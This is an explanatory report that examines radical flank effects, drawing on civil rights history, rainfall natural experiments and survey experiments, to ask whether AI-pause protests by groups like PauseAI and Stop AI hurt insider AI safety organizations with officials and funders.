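# Radical flank effects and AI safety funders' fear of protest backlash

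## What is a radical flank effect, and who fears one in AI safety?

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more radical activists help or harm its moderate groups. Jo Freeman, a political scientist and feminist, introduced the phrase "radical flank" in 1975 to describe the more revolutionary women's groups of the time. Other feminists "could appear respectable" next to them. The sociologist Herbert Haines later named the effect in his research on the American civil rights movement. He found that moderate Black organizations took in more money as radical ones emerged. Other researchers have since looked for the effect in environmental campaigns, animal advocacy and struggles against governments.

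Many organizations in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, depend on the good opinion of officials and AI companies. In 2023 activists began to protest for a pause, usually through an international agreement, in the development of more powerful general-purpose AI. Some funders and policy groups worried that the protests would make officials and companies think less of them. Such a backlash could be possible without having happened, and even if it did happen, it might be a poor reason to withhold money from organizing, which means recruiting, training and coordinating members of the public for sustained political action.

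### Two signs and five outcomes

A positive radical flank effect occurs when the presence of radicals brings moderate groups more support, money or access. The usual explanation is a contrast effect, in which moderates look more reasonable because the audience compares them with the radicals. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), who study mass nonviolent campaigns, list several ways the effect could happen, drawn from earlier work. Radicals may make moderates seem less threatening to elites, bring them support from the public or third parties, or set off a political crisis that ends in the moderates' favour.

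A negative radical flank effect occurs when radicals cause moderates in the same movement to lose support, and the usual explanation is guilt by association. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, an article on activism against businesses, calls this the "comparison effect", in which the moderates come to look just as extreme as the radicals. The explanations for positive and negative effects both begin with an audience that sees the two groups as part of one cause. They differ in whether the audience then distinguishes between the groups, which is part of why it is hard to predict whether the effect will be positive or negative.

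The political scientist Devashree Gupta also considered how the radicals fare, since both wings can gain or lose together. In her model, the moderates first decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and the government or other target then grants or refuses concessions. If the moderates have distanced themselves and the target concedes, only they benefit. If the target refuses and is strong, the whole movement loses, whatever the moderates did. But if the target refuses and is weak, moderates who distanced themselves lose ground to the radicals, when they would otherwise have shared in a win.

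"Backlash" is a loose word in these arguments because it can refer to a fall in any of five things:

- support for the radical group itself
- support for the moderate groups
- support for the cause, for instance the belief that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need action
- support for a particular policy, such as a treaty that halts the training of larger models
- access to officials, meaning who gets the meeting and whose draft gets read

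These measures can move in opposite directions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, gave an example in the newsletter Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked it for that, and the group itself declared that its direct action had failed. Yet Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups gained traction and policy changed. It is harder to say how much of that the roadblocks caused, since energy prices were also rising at the time. Still, the example shows why a poll on the radicals' popularity cannot replace the other four measures.

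Access to officials doesn't always change policy, either. PauseAI, a protest organization, held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. By its account, one member of the Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but asked for more public support, and no action followed. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*, a digest of research for animal advocates, relays a recommendation to study the effects on government, the public and companies separately. That advice suits AI safety well, because the fear there is mostly about how officials and companies will react, while public opinion is easiest to measure.

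### The funders and the groups

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's main funder, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. (The newsletter discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.) Coefficient Giving's grant recommendations go to donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants largely on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

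Insider groups work through research, policy advice and relations with officials or AI companies. Their allies hold jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. Transformer credits this "inside game" with results that include the UK's AI Security Institute and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded. ControlAI, founded in 2023, is harder to classify. It organizes no demonstrations and has done insider work by persuading British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk from AI. But it also runs showy advertising campaigns, and its explanation of its strategy includes more than 500 words of criticism of Open Philanthropy.

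Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. PauseAI Global, led by chief executive Maxime Fournes, now coordinates a federation of national groups and says it has run on less than $600,000 since it began. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own approach, led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. PauseAI Global's staff concede that the shared name confuses people.

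Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, according to PauseAI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI is best known for civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, organizes marches. Its single demand, which Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes from the group's website, is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if every other major lab credibly does the same.

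Pull the Plug is the newest of these. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain around the end of 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop. The group has about 300 members, according to *Pull the plug*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a Guardian article from October 2026. Its organizers told the Guardian that their anonymous funder works in the AI industry.

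### Radical compared with whom?

In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines calls a group radical to the degree that relevant audiences consider its objectives, rhetoric or tactics illegitimate, so none of these groups is radical in itself. A group can be radical in one respect and mild in another. PauseAI demands a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development but forbids its members to break the law. Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies is arguably milder, but its members barge into industry dinners and shout.

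To someone who briefs ministers, PauseAI may well be the flank. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht has warned that a popular strategy exposes reasonable AI safety organizations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters", and he did not limit the warning to people who break the law. PauseAI sees itself quite differently. It borrows a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American activist and strategist who argued that a durable movement needs people in four roles. In PauseAI's version for AI safety they look like this:

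- The Citizen is the part of the public that understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal. Science communicators and well-known experts help to build that understanding.
- The Reformer works inside institutions, briefing politicians and drafting policy. PauseAI names ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organization, as examples.
- The Change Agent educates and organizes citizens until politicians face a constituency that they can see and count. PauseAI claims this role.
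- The Rebel forces the issue onto the public agenda from the margins, through defiance. PauseAI assigns this role to groups that build on general anti-AI feeling.

PauseAI admits that most people would call it a Rebel because it protests. It says it protests to show how large and serious its constituency is, and that it keeps its protests orderly and mainstream in tone. It also worries about its own radical flank, listing violent or illegal factions attaching themselves to it as one way it could fail, and it rates the damage as catastrophic unless it reacts fast. According to Formosa Deportiva, Fournes called the kind of direct action Pull the Plug favours "extremely counterproductive" and predicted "an immune response" from wider society. PauseAI had organized a march with Pull the Plug eight months earlier.

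Each group therefore fears the one more radical than itself. *Waves of Contention*, a comparison of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, uses terms that fit this pattern rather well. It finds a "conservative flank" that links a movement to state officials, with moderates as the bridge between that flank and the radicals. Insider groups would be the conservative flank, PauseAI the moderates, and Stop AI the radicals. But on Haines's definition, officials decide which groups count as radical, whether or not they know PauseAI's scheme or anyone else's.

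### The protests from 2023 to late 2026

- 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, published an open letter in March calling for a pause. It inspired PauseAI's central demand, and the first small protests followed.
- May 2024: About 20 people chanted outside the UK's technology ministry in London while other PauseAI groups protested elsewhere. The Wired report that Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* excerpts has them hesitating over their own chant.
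- September 2025: Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic in San Francisco, and Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter coached Sheremet on nutrition by video call, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).
- November 2025: OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over alleged threats from a man with links to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.
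- February 2026: More than 300 people, by the count of PauseAI (2026), marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. A PauseAI protest the summer before had drawn a few dozen.
- March 2026: Nearly 200 people marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with Stop the AI Race, as Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports.
- April 2026: An attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
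- July 2026: Stop the AI Race marched again in San Francisco. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle.
- September 2026: Dozens marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, where they asked San Francisco's leaders to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).
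- October 2026: A nationwide American protest on October 20 called for a freeze on rapid AI development, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally at OpenAI. The partners on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organizer's page, include National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement.
- November 2026: Protesters gathered in several places on the day Anthropic's shares went public, and a new hunger strike began outside its offices, Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports. Hundreds marched to Downing Street with PauseAI UK on November 21, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

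### The fear as a chain of four claims

For a protest to damage an insider group in the way that funders feared, four things have to be true:

1. Officials notice the protest.
2. They connect it with insider groups.
3. They think less of those groups as a result.
4. They act on that lower opinion, for instance by refusing a meeting or ignoring advice.

The first claim was doubtful for a protest of 20 people on a side street in 2024, but it is much easier to believe of a national walkout backed by a nurses' union. Such broad support may weaken the second claim, though, because an official has less reason to connect an AI safety think tank with a nurses' union than with PauseAI, whose activists share the think tank's vocabulary and sometimes its social circle.

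Two examples give some reason to expect people to confuse one group with another. After the attack on Altman's home, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune (2026) that it is "easy to conflate" the movements that warn about AI, and stressed the difference between violent groups and those that want regulation or a pause. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) lists Pull the Plug and PauseAI one after the other, each with a line about its aims. Neither example involves an official or an insider group, so they support the second claim only by analogy.

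Another critic in the same Fortune article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, instead blamed prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for insisting that human extinction is imminent. She said nobody should be surprised when someone is then driven to extreme action. This kind of guilt by association can arise from a shared argument alone, without any protest. Many insider groups also warn of extinction, so a funder who refused every protest group would not remove the association.

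Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the third claim. An official who connects the protesters with the think tank may think less of the think tank, or may welcome a group from the same cause that has brought a draft bill. The fourth claim is the hardest to observe, because officials who stop answering emails seldom explain why, and an official can think poorly of a group but keep using its research.

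The harm occurs only if all four claims hold, so their probabilities multiply. If a funder gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that a given protest does this kind of damage is one in sixteen. If the funder gives each claim a 90% chance instead, it is about two in three.

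## What does history show about radicals' effect on moderates?

The best-known study of whether radicals turn an audience against moderates concerns donors to the American civil rights movement. Popular accounts held that Black militants had caused a "white backlash" against the whole movement. Haines tested this in a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*. He reasoned that if the militants had put white supporters off, moderate organizations should have received less outside money as militancy grew, but he found that they received more.

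### Money for the civil rights movement

Haines ranked seven organizations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He gathered figures on how much money each received between 1952 and 1970 from individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, companies, social clubs and government.

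Morgan (1990) reviewed Haines's book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965, income at CORE and SNCC generally fell. Haines concluded that white donors who had once thought groups like the NAACP radical came to support them when more radical alternatives appeared.

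Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of his figures, as Morgan points out, partly because SCLC and CORE would not open their full accounts. His records for moderate groups such as the NAACP were thorough, so the gaps weaken his main finding less than they weaken the idea that donors moved their money from the radicals to the moderates.

Haines also credited the militants with helping to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and two laws on poverty and education. These laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis. He argued that officials who faced both moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones. By Morgan's account, Haines named the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers among the groups that made moderates more acceptable, but the Panthers formed in 1966, too late to have helped pass any of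 the four laws.

Several other things could have raised the moderates' income. The rise began in 1957, but students didn't found SNCC until 1960, and SNCC and CORE took up Black Power only in 1966. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) describes the movement's poor prospects in 1959, when civil rights bills had usually died in Senate committees run by segregationists or passed with amendments that made them nearly useless. By 1965 the movement had won two major laws. Donors may have given more because it was winning, and success tends to attract radicals as well.

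Some of the increase that Haines measured might have come without any radicals, because philanthropy was already growing. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an article critical of the movement's wealthy funders, cites Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, who found that giving to social movements had risen steadily since the early 1950s.

The Ford Foundation's grants are harder to classify. *Funding a Social Movement*, a Rockefeller Archive Center article reprinted by Greater Diversity News, reports that in the late 1960s the grants favoured established organizations in education and law, and that by far the largest went to two groups. The foundation may simply have preferred large, respectable grantees, but the article also quotes the scholar Karen Ferguson, who argues that the liberal establishment wanted to "domesticate black power". If she is right, fear of radicals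 did bring moderates money, but from donors with an agenda of their own. Another scholar, Megan Ming Francis, calls this kind of donor influence "movement capture". In her example, from the 1920s to the 1940s, a funder shifted the NAACP's focus from lynching to education.

So Haines has good evidence that militancy did not starve the moderates of money, and weaker evidence that it fed them.

### Campaigns with armed wings

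Chenoweth and Schock object that Haines measured money, which helps a movement only if the movement later gets what it wants, so they measured success instead. They studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved all of its stated aims within a year of its peak and had visibly contributed to the result. Some campaigns had their own armed wing, while others took place in the same country as a separate armed group.

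| Campaign | Succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No armed flank | 35 of 58 | 60% |
| Any armed flank | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| Armed wing inside the movement | 12 of 29 | 41% |
| Separate armed group only | 10 of 19 | 53% |

If armed flanks made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 60% and 46% would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The gap for armed wings inside the movement is wider, but one that large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. Chenoweth and Schock found no clear effect in either direction when they controlled for factors such as population and democracy, but with so few campaigns, they could easily have missed a medium-sized effect.

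Chenoweth and Schock found that campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for other campaigns, after adjusting for the size of the country. Larger campaigns won more often, so armed groups might hurt a campaign's chances by discouraging ordinary people from joining. Causation could also run the other way, since a campaign that attracts few people may take up arms to compensate. Chenoweth and Schock call this perhaps the most troubling problem with their statistics.

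The effect of a radical flank can depend heavily on circumstances, as it did in South Africa. When the African National Congress turned to armed struggle in the early 1960s, the government jailed its commanders for life, and mass civil resistance stopped for more than a decade. In the 1980s the armed wing was still active, but its attacks were restrained and aimed mostly at facilities, while an alliance of hundreds of organizations ran strikes and boycotts. The armed wing gave those protesters symbols and raised their morale. Chenoweth and Schock judge that it may have helped slightly in the 1980s, but give most of the credit to unarmed resistance.

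Later research is more firmly negative about armed flanks. Chenoweth (2023), in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, concludes that organized armed violence appears to lower a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while unarmed violence such as rioting has more ambiguous effects. AI safety has no armed wing, so this research provides little evidence about the effects of a march or a blocked door. But it is evidence against the idea that moderates generally gain from a flank that frightens people.

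### What 1960s protests did to votes

An early version of political scientist Omar Wasow's research on voters, which Chenoweth and Schock describe, covered thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Voters near violent protests voted Republican in higher proportions, while more frequent nonviolent protest was associated with more Democratic votes. In national polls, people tended to name "law and order" as the country's top priority when violent protests were more common, and civil rights when nonviolent protests were more common.

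Wasow's explanation is that protesters influence what the news covers, and the news then influences what voters worry about. He calls this "agenda seeding". Peaceful marchers drew coverage of civil rights, especially when police attacked them, while riots drew coverage of crime and disorder.

Haines's findings about donations and Wasow's about votes can both be right. A liberal donor might have given more to the NAACP in the same month that a white voter near a riot decided to vote Republican. A funder who looked only at moderate groups' budgets would miss the lost votes.

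But counties with many peaceful protests may already have been moving towards the Democrats. To show that the protests changed votes, researchers need something that affects who protests but doesn't otherwise affect how people vote.

### Rain as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, chance divides people or places into comparable groups, roughly as a researcher would in a trial. Rain can divide places this way for studies of protests, because organizers often cancel when it rains and fewer people turn up.

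The Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) found that good weather that day led to more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. The paper compared later votes in counties that were unusually wet or dry for the place and date, to avoid simply comparing wet parts of the country with dry ones. If rain that day could change votes only by shrinking the rallies, any difference in the vote must come from the rallies.

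Two tests can check that assumption. Rain in April 2009 should not predict how a county voted in 2008, before the rallies, and it did not. Rain on other days should also predict the later vote less strongly than rain on the day of the rallies. The economists ran this placebo test on hundreds of other dates, and *Do Political Protests Matter?* reports that none between 1980 and 2008 produced a cumulative effect as large.

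Michael Dickens reviewed five natural experiments of this kind in *Do Protests Work?* (2025). He was checking an earlier review by Social Change Lab, which had drawn on many weaker studies. One reader commenting on *Protest movements*, a post about Social Change Lab's research, had complained that it graded the strength of evidence by counting the studies in favour. Dickens left out studies that showed only that protests and results occurred together. The table gives one main result from each experiment.

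| Protests | Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Dickens's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 | High quality |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote | −5.56 | Medium quality |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 | Failed its placebo tests |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.48 | Medium quality |
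| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental goals | +0.90 | High quality |

Wasow's figure for violent protests is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from under one point to more than ten. He had no natural experiment for peaceful civil rights protests, so his evidence that they helped is weaker than his evidence that violence hurt. In the Black Lives Matter study, rainfall in six of nine periods without the protests also seemed to predict the vote, so Dickens left that study out of his main calculations. The Women's March researchers found that rain did not predict attendance and had to use a mixture of other weather measures.

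In the Earth Day study, rain on April 22, 1970, which kept people away from the first Earth Day, predicted more birth defects in the same counties in the 1980s, while rain on other days did not. The proposed explanation is that larger demonstrations built support for environmental protection, which later reduced pollution.

Dickens combined only two studies, one on the Tea Party and one on the Women's March, and estimated that if another 1% of the population joins a protest, the side it favours gains about 12 percentage points of vote share. When he added hypothetical studies that found no effect, to account for unpublished results, the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

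He concluded with 90% confidence that protests work "in certain contexts". He also disclosed that he had given money to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. His confidence seems reasonable for large peaceful protests in the United States, but all of his cases were nationwide protests with demands that were already fairly mainstream. He acknowledged that protests for more radical positions might be more likely to backfire. The AI marches of 2026 mostly drew hundreds of people, and a worldwide halt to AI development is a more radical demand than lower taxes.

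The evidence is also thinnest for policymakers, the audience that AI safety funders worry about most. Social Change Lab had low confidence that protests influence what policymakers believe, and Dickens notes that none of the natural experiments tested this. Quartz's *Political protests are effective, but not for the reason you think* attributes the Tea Party result to people becoming politically active, and says that crowd size did not work as a signal to policymakers. The voting figures fit that account, because the rallies raised the Republican vote without lowering the Democratic one. Madestam et al. did find an effect on policymaking, but elected politicians have reasons to respond to newly active voters that civil servants and AI companies don't share.

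These studies measure how protest affects a cause or a party, not how radicals affect moderates. Those that use rainfall to estimate the effect of protest can't separate radicals' influence from moderates', because rain keeps both at home. The distinction between helping a party and helping its moderates matters for the Tea Party, which looks like a success in the table because it brought the Republicans votes. It also backed primary challengers against moderate Republicans, and some of those moderates' careers ended as a result.

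### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's near-halt to genetically modified (GM) crops is an encouraging precedent for people who hope that protest can pause AI. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had not heard of the technology, and Europe had essentially no rules on it until 1990. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

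Governments and shops soon acted against GM crops. In 1997 many European countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and other campaigners pressed supermarkets, and the major chains dropped GM ingredients between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five governments began an unofficial moratorium by refusing new GM approvals. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

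The movement against genetically modified crops also had a radical flank, whose activists destroyed trial fields, often in secret, to make the trials more expensive. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because of the destruction. Mainstream environmental groups kept their ties with these activists, many of whom were acquitted in court. The flank does not seem to have hurt the moderates much. It is harder to say whether it helped them, because mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were alarming the public in the same period.

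GM crops are a good comparison for AI in some respects. They were also a new and very profitable technology backed by powerful companies, and opponents stopped them even though the technology had not caused a disaster. Small stunts were enough to get press coverage, such as when activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters.

The campaign against GM crops had much easier political conditions, though. Green parties were in several European governments, while no governing party had supported a pause in AI when protests for one began in 2023. A single country could keep GM crops out of its own fields, but a lasting AI pause would probably need an international agreement. Supermarkets could drop GM food at little cost because shoppers gained almost nothing from it, whereas many people use AI every day and like it. OpenAI's value in 2023 was close to Monsanto's in the late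 1990s, about $25 billion, but it is now many times that.

The comparison fails for flank effects because campaigners against GM crops had no allies at Monsanto to lose. Insider groups do have allies at AI companies, so guilt by association could hurt them far more. Europe's GM rules are also evidence only that campaigners can win, not that they were right, since many plant scientists consider the rules a mistake.

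### Famous movements and shared causes

People cite GM crops and civil rights in these debates partly because those campaigners won. Historians and funders are less likely to write about a movement that its radicals ruined early on. Chenoweth and Schock make a similar complaint about research on positive flank effects, noting that most of it examines a single movement, often an American one.

The sociologist William Gamson avoided this problem by choosing 53 groups at random from those that had challenged the American political system between 1800 and 1945. Groups willing to use force tended to do better for themselves. But Chenoweth and Schock report that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was pursuing the same interests. Jack Goldstone later reanalyzed the data and found that political circumstances mattered more than anything about the groups.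 Gamson's sample is old and small, but it is a better guide to an unknown movement than the civil rights movement is. It gives moderates little reason to expect help from radicals.

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem that radicals and moderates often grow for the same reasons. An injustice that drives students into a militant group can also lead a foundation to fund a moderate one. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who reads about the radicals. Polls taken just before and after a climate protest reduce it because they leave less time for other causes to intervene. Historical comparisons of budgets have neither advantage. If insider AI safety groups raised more money after PauseAI began protesting in 2023, the protests might have helped, but so might the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier, which gave both donors and protesters a reason to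 worry about AI.

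## What do experiments find when a radical group appears beside a moderate one?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with 2,772 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group. The researchers randomly varied only what participants read beforehand about another group in the same movement.

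### What the participants read

In the animal rights experiment, each participant first read one of four accounts of an activist group. The group demanded either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to human use of animals. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins, or they blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and drenched streets and delivery trucks in blood and entrails, with some also advocating violence against farmers. After rating this group, all participants read the same account of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, whose members sing, chant and give speeches outside farms and company headquarters. They then rated that group too.

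The climate experiment had the same design. Depending on the version, a group called Climate Action Today wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In every version, the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

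Real radicals usually combine radical tactics with a radical agenda, but the four versions let Simpson and colleagues separate the two. Average support for the moderates was higher when the other group used radical tactics, at 5.25 versus 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and 73.15 versus 69.31 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. A radical agenda had no detectable effect on the moderate climate group. In the animal rights experiment, it led people to identify somewhat more with the moderates, but not to support them more.

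Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from a group's actions than from its carefully worded aims. But the tactics also differed more than the agendas did. Participants in the climate experiment rated the radical tactics about 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, while the agendas were 26 points apart. Participants still clearly noticed the agenda. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals lowered support for the group making the demand by 1.93 points, about twice as much as the blood and blockades did. So these experiments give moderates little reason to expect to gain or lose support because of a group that has radical demands but moderate tactics.

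### How large is the effect?

The gain of 3.84 points in the climate experiment is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the spread in people's answers. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically fall from the average, was 27.71 among people who had read about radical tactics and 27.84 among the others. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation:

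(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The animal rights experiment also gives an effect of about 0.14 (0.24 ÷ 1.70). By a common rule of thumb, even 0.2 is a small effect.

Suppose we pick at random one participant who read about radical tactics and one who didn't. With an effect of 0.14, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect. Because of sampling error, the true gain in support could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6.5 points out of 100.

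In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. Anyone who cared equally about both groups' popularity would therefore have preferred that the radical group not use those tactics.

### From contrast to identification to support

Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to a contrast effect, in which people judge things partly against whatever standard is fresh in their minds. Participants who had just read about stones and bottles rated the radicalness of Global Warming Warning's tactics at 14.94, while those who had read about marches rated the same tactics at 19.14.

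On this account, the contrast raises support for the moderate group by making people identify with it more, meaning they feel more similar to it. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with activists who seem reasonable, and they support activists they identify with. Average identification with Global Warming Warning was 59.02 when the other group used radical tactics and 53.78 when it used moderate ones. People were also more willing to sign Global Warming Warning's petition or attend its events when the other group was radical.

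The statistics fit this sequence, though the full path from contrast through identification to support seems to account for only about 0.6 to 1.9 of the 3.84 points. They can't establish the order of the steps, because Simpson and colleagues randomly assigned what participants read about the other group but only measured how much participants identified with the moderates. Some may have identified with Global Warming Warning because they already supported it.

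Simpson and colleagues also found a hint of guilt by association. Participants who had read about radical tactics thought other people would approve more of the moderate group. Once the researchers adjusted for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. They took this as a sign that people transferred some of their dislike of the radicals to the moderates, but that other influences outweighed it.

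The design may have favoured a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes them easy to compare. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that with a longer gap, a bad impression of the radicals might instead worsen people's view of the moderates.

### Three kinds of movement

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) independently tested a similar idea in *The Radical Flank*, before the results of Simpson and colleagues came out. Their participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups in one movement. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. The all-violent version let the researchers compare radicals who appear beside moderates with radicals who appear beside other radicals.

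In the British study, 485 participants read about a fictional university that was cutting back on environmentally friendly food at its events. The larger group, PlanetVeg, demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. In the mixed version, the smaller group, SuperGreens, harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful, an effect size of 0.50. In the random-pair comparison, the person who had read about violence would be the stronger supporter of PlanetVeg about 64% of the time. SuperGreens did slightly worse beside a peaceful group than beside a violent one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

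The American study, with 455 participants, found nearly the opposite. It described a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County. One group hung banners and wore protest T-shirts to the mayor's speech, while the other rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the radicals was lower beside a peaceful group, averaging 1.91, than beside another violent one, where it averaged 2.70. Support for the moderates averaged 3.83 beside radicals and 3.56 beside another peaceful group, a difference that could well be due to chance.

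Dasch and colleagues don't know why the two studies differ. One possibility they raise is that the American article described the groups as a single movement that had split over tactics, whereas the British article mentioned no shared past. The studies also differed in issue and participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the split.

The British result also does not fit the contrast account well. On that account, PlanetVeg gained because the violent group made it look milder, so people should have rated it as less extreme. They rated it as slightly more extreme, at 2.32 instead of 2.08. They also identified with PlanetVeg more, so they may have wanted a respectable group to side with once the other had behaved badly, but that is a different explanation from the one Simpson and colleagues tested.

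In a self-published student report, *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated two versions of the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect on support for PlanetVeg. The table shows all five comparisons on the same scale, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published results.

| Comparison | People compared | Effect on moderates' support | Approximate range |
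|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, United States | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

The British study's result differs from the others. Kane's result is evidence against an effect as large as 0.50, but it is quite compatible with one of 0.14. Kane notes other possible reasons for the difference, including a sample with fewer women and conservatives and signs that some participants had not read the questions closely.

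### Experiments that point the other way

Two of the researchers who found a gain for moderates had already published evidence that extreme tactics backfire. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. People supported a movement less when its activists used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause.

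People who shared the activists' politics reacted badly too. *Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that conservatives became less favourable towards anti-abortion activists who had blocked a clinic entrance, and that liberals became less favourable towards protesters who had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. In the later experiments, Feinberg and colleagues found that observers thought the actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement, so they identified with it less and then supported it less.

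The "dilemma" is that extreme tactics can also win publicity and put pressure on institutions. The evidence for those benefits comes from earlier research; the six experiments tested only the effect on support. Activists may not see a dilemma. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they expected such tactics to increase public support.

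Feinberg and colleagues measured how extreme tactics affect the movement whose activists use them, and Simpson and colleagues likewise found that radical tactics hurt the group using them. Neither finding rules out a benefit to a moderate group alongside the radical one.

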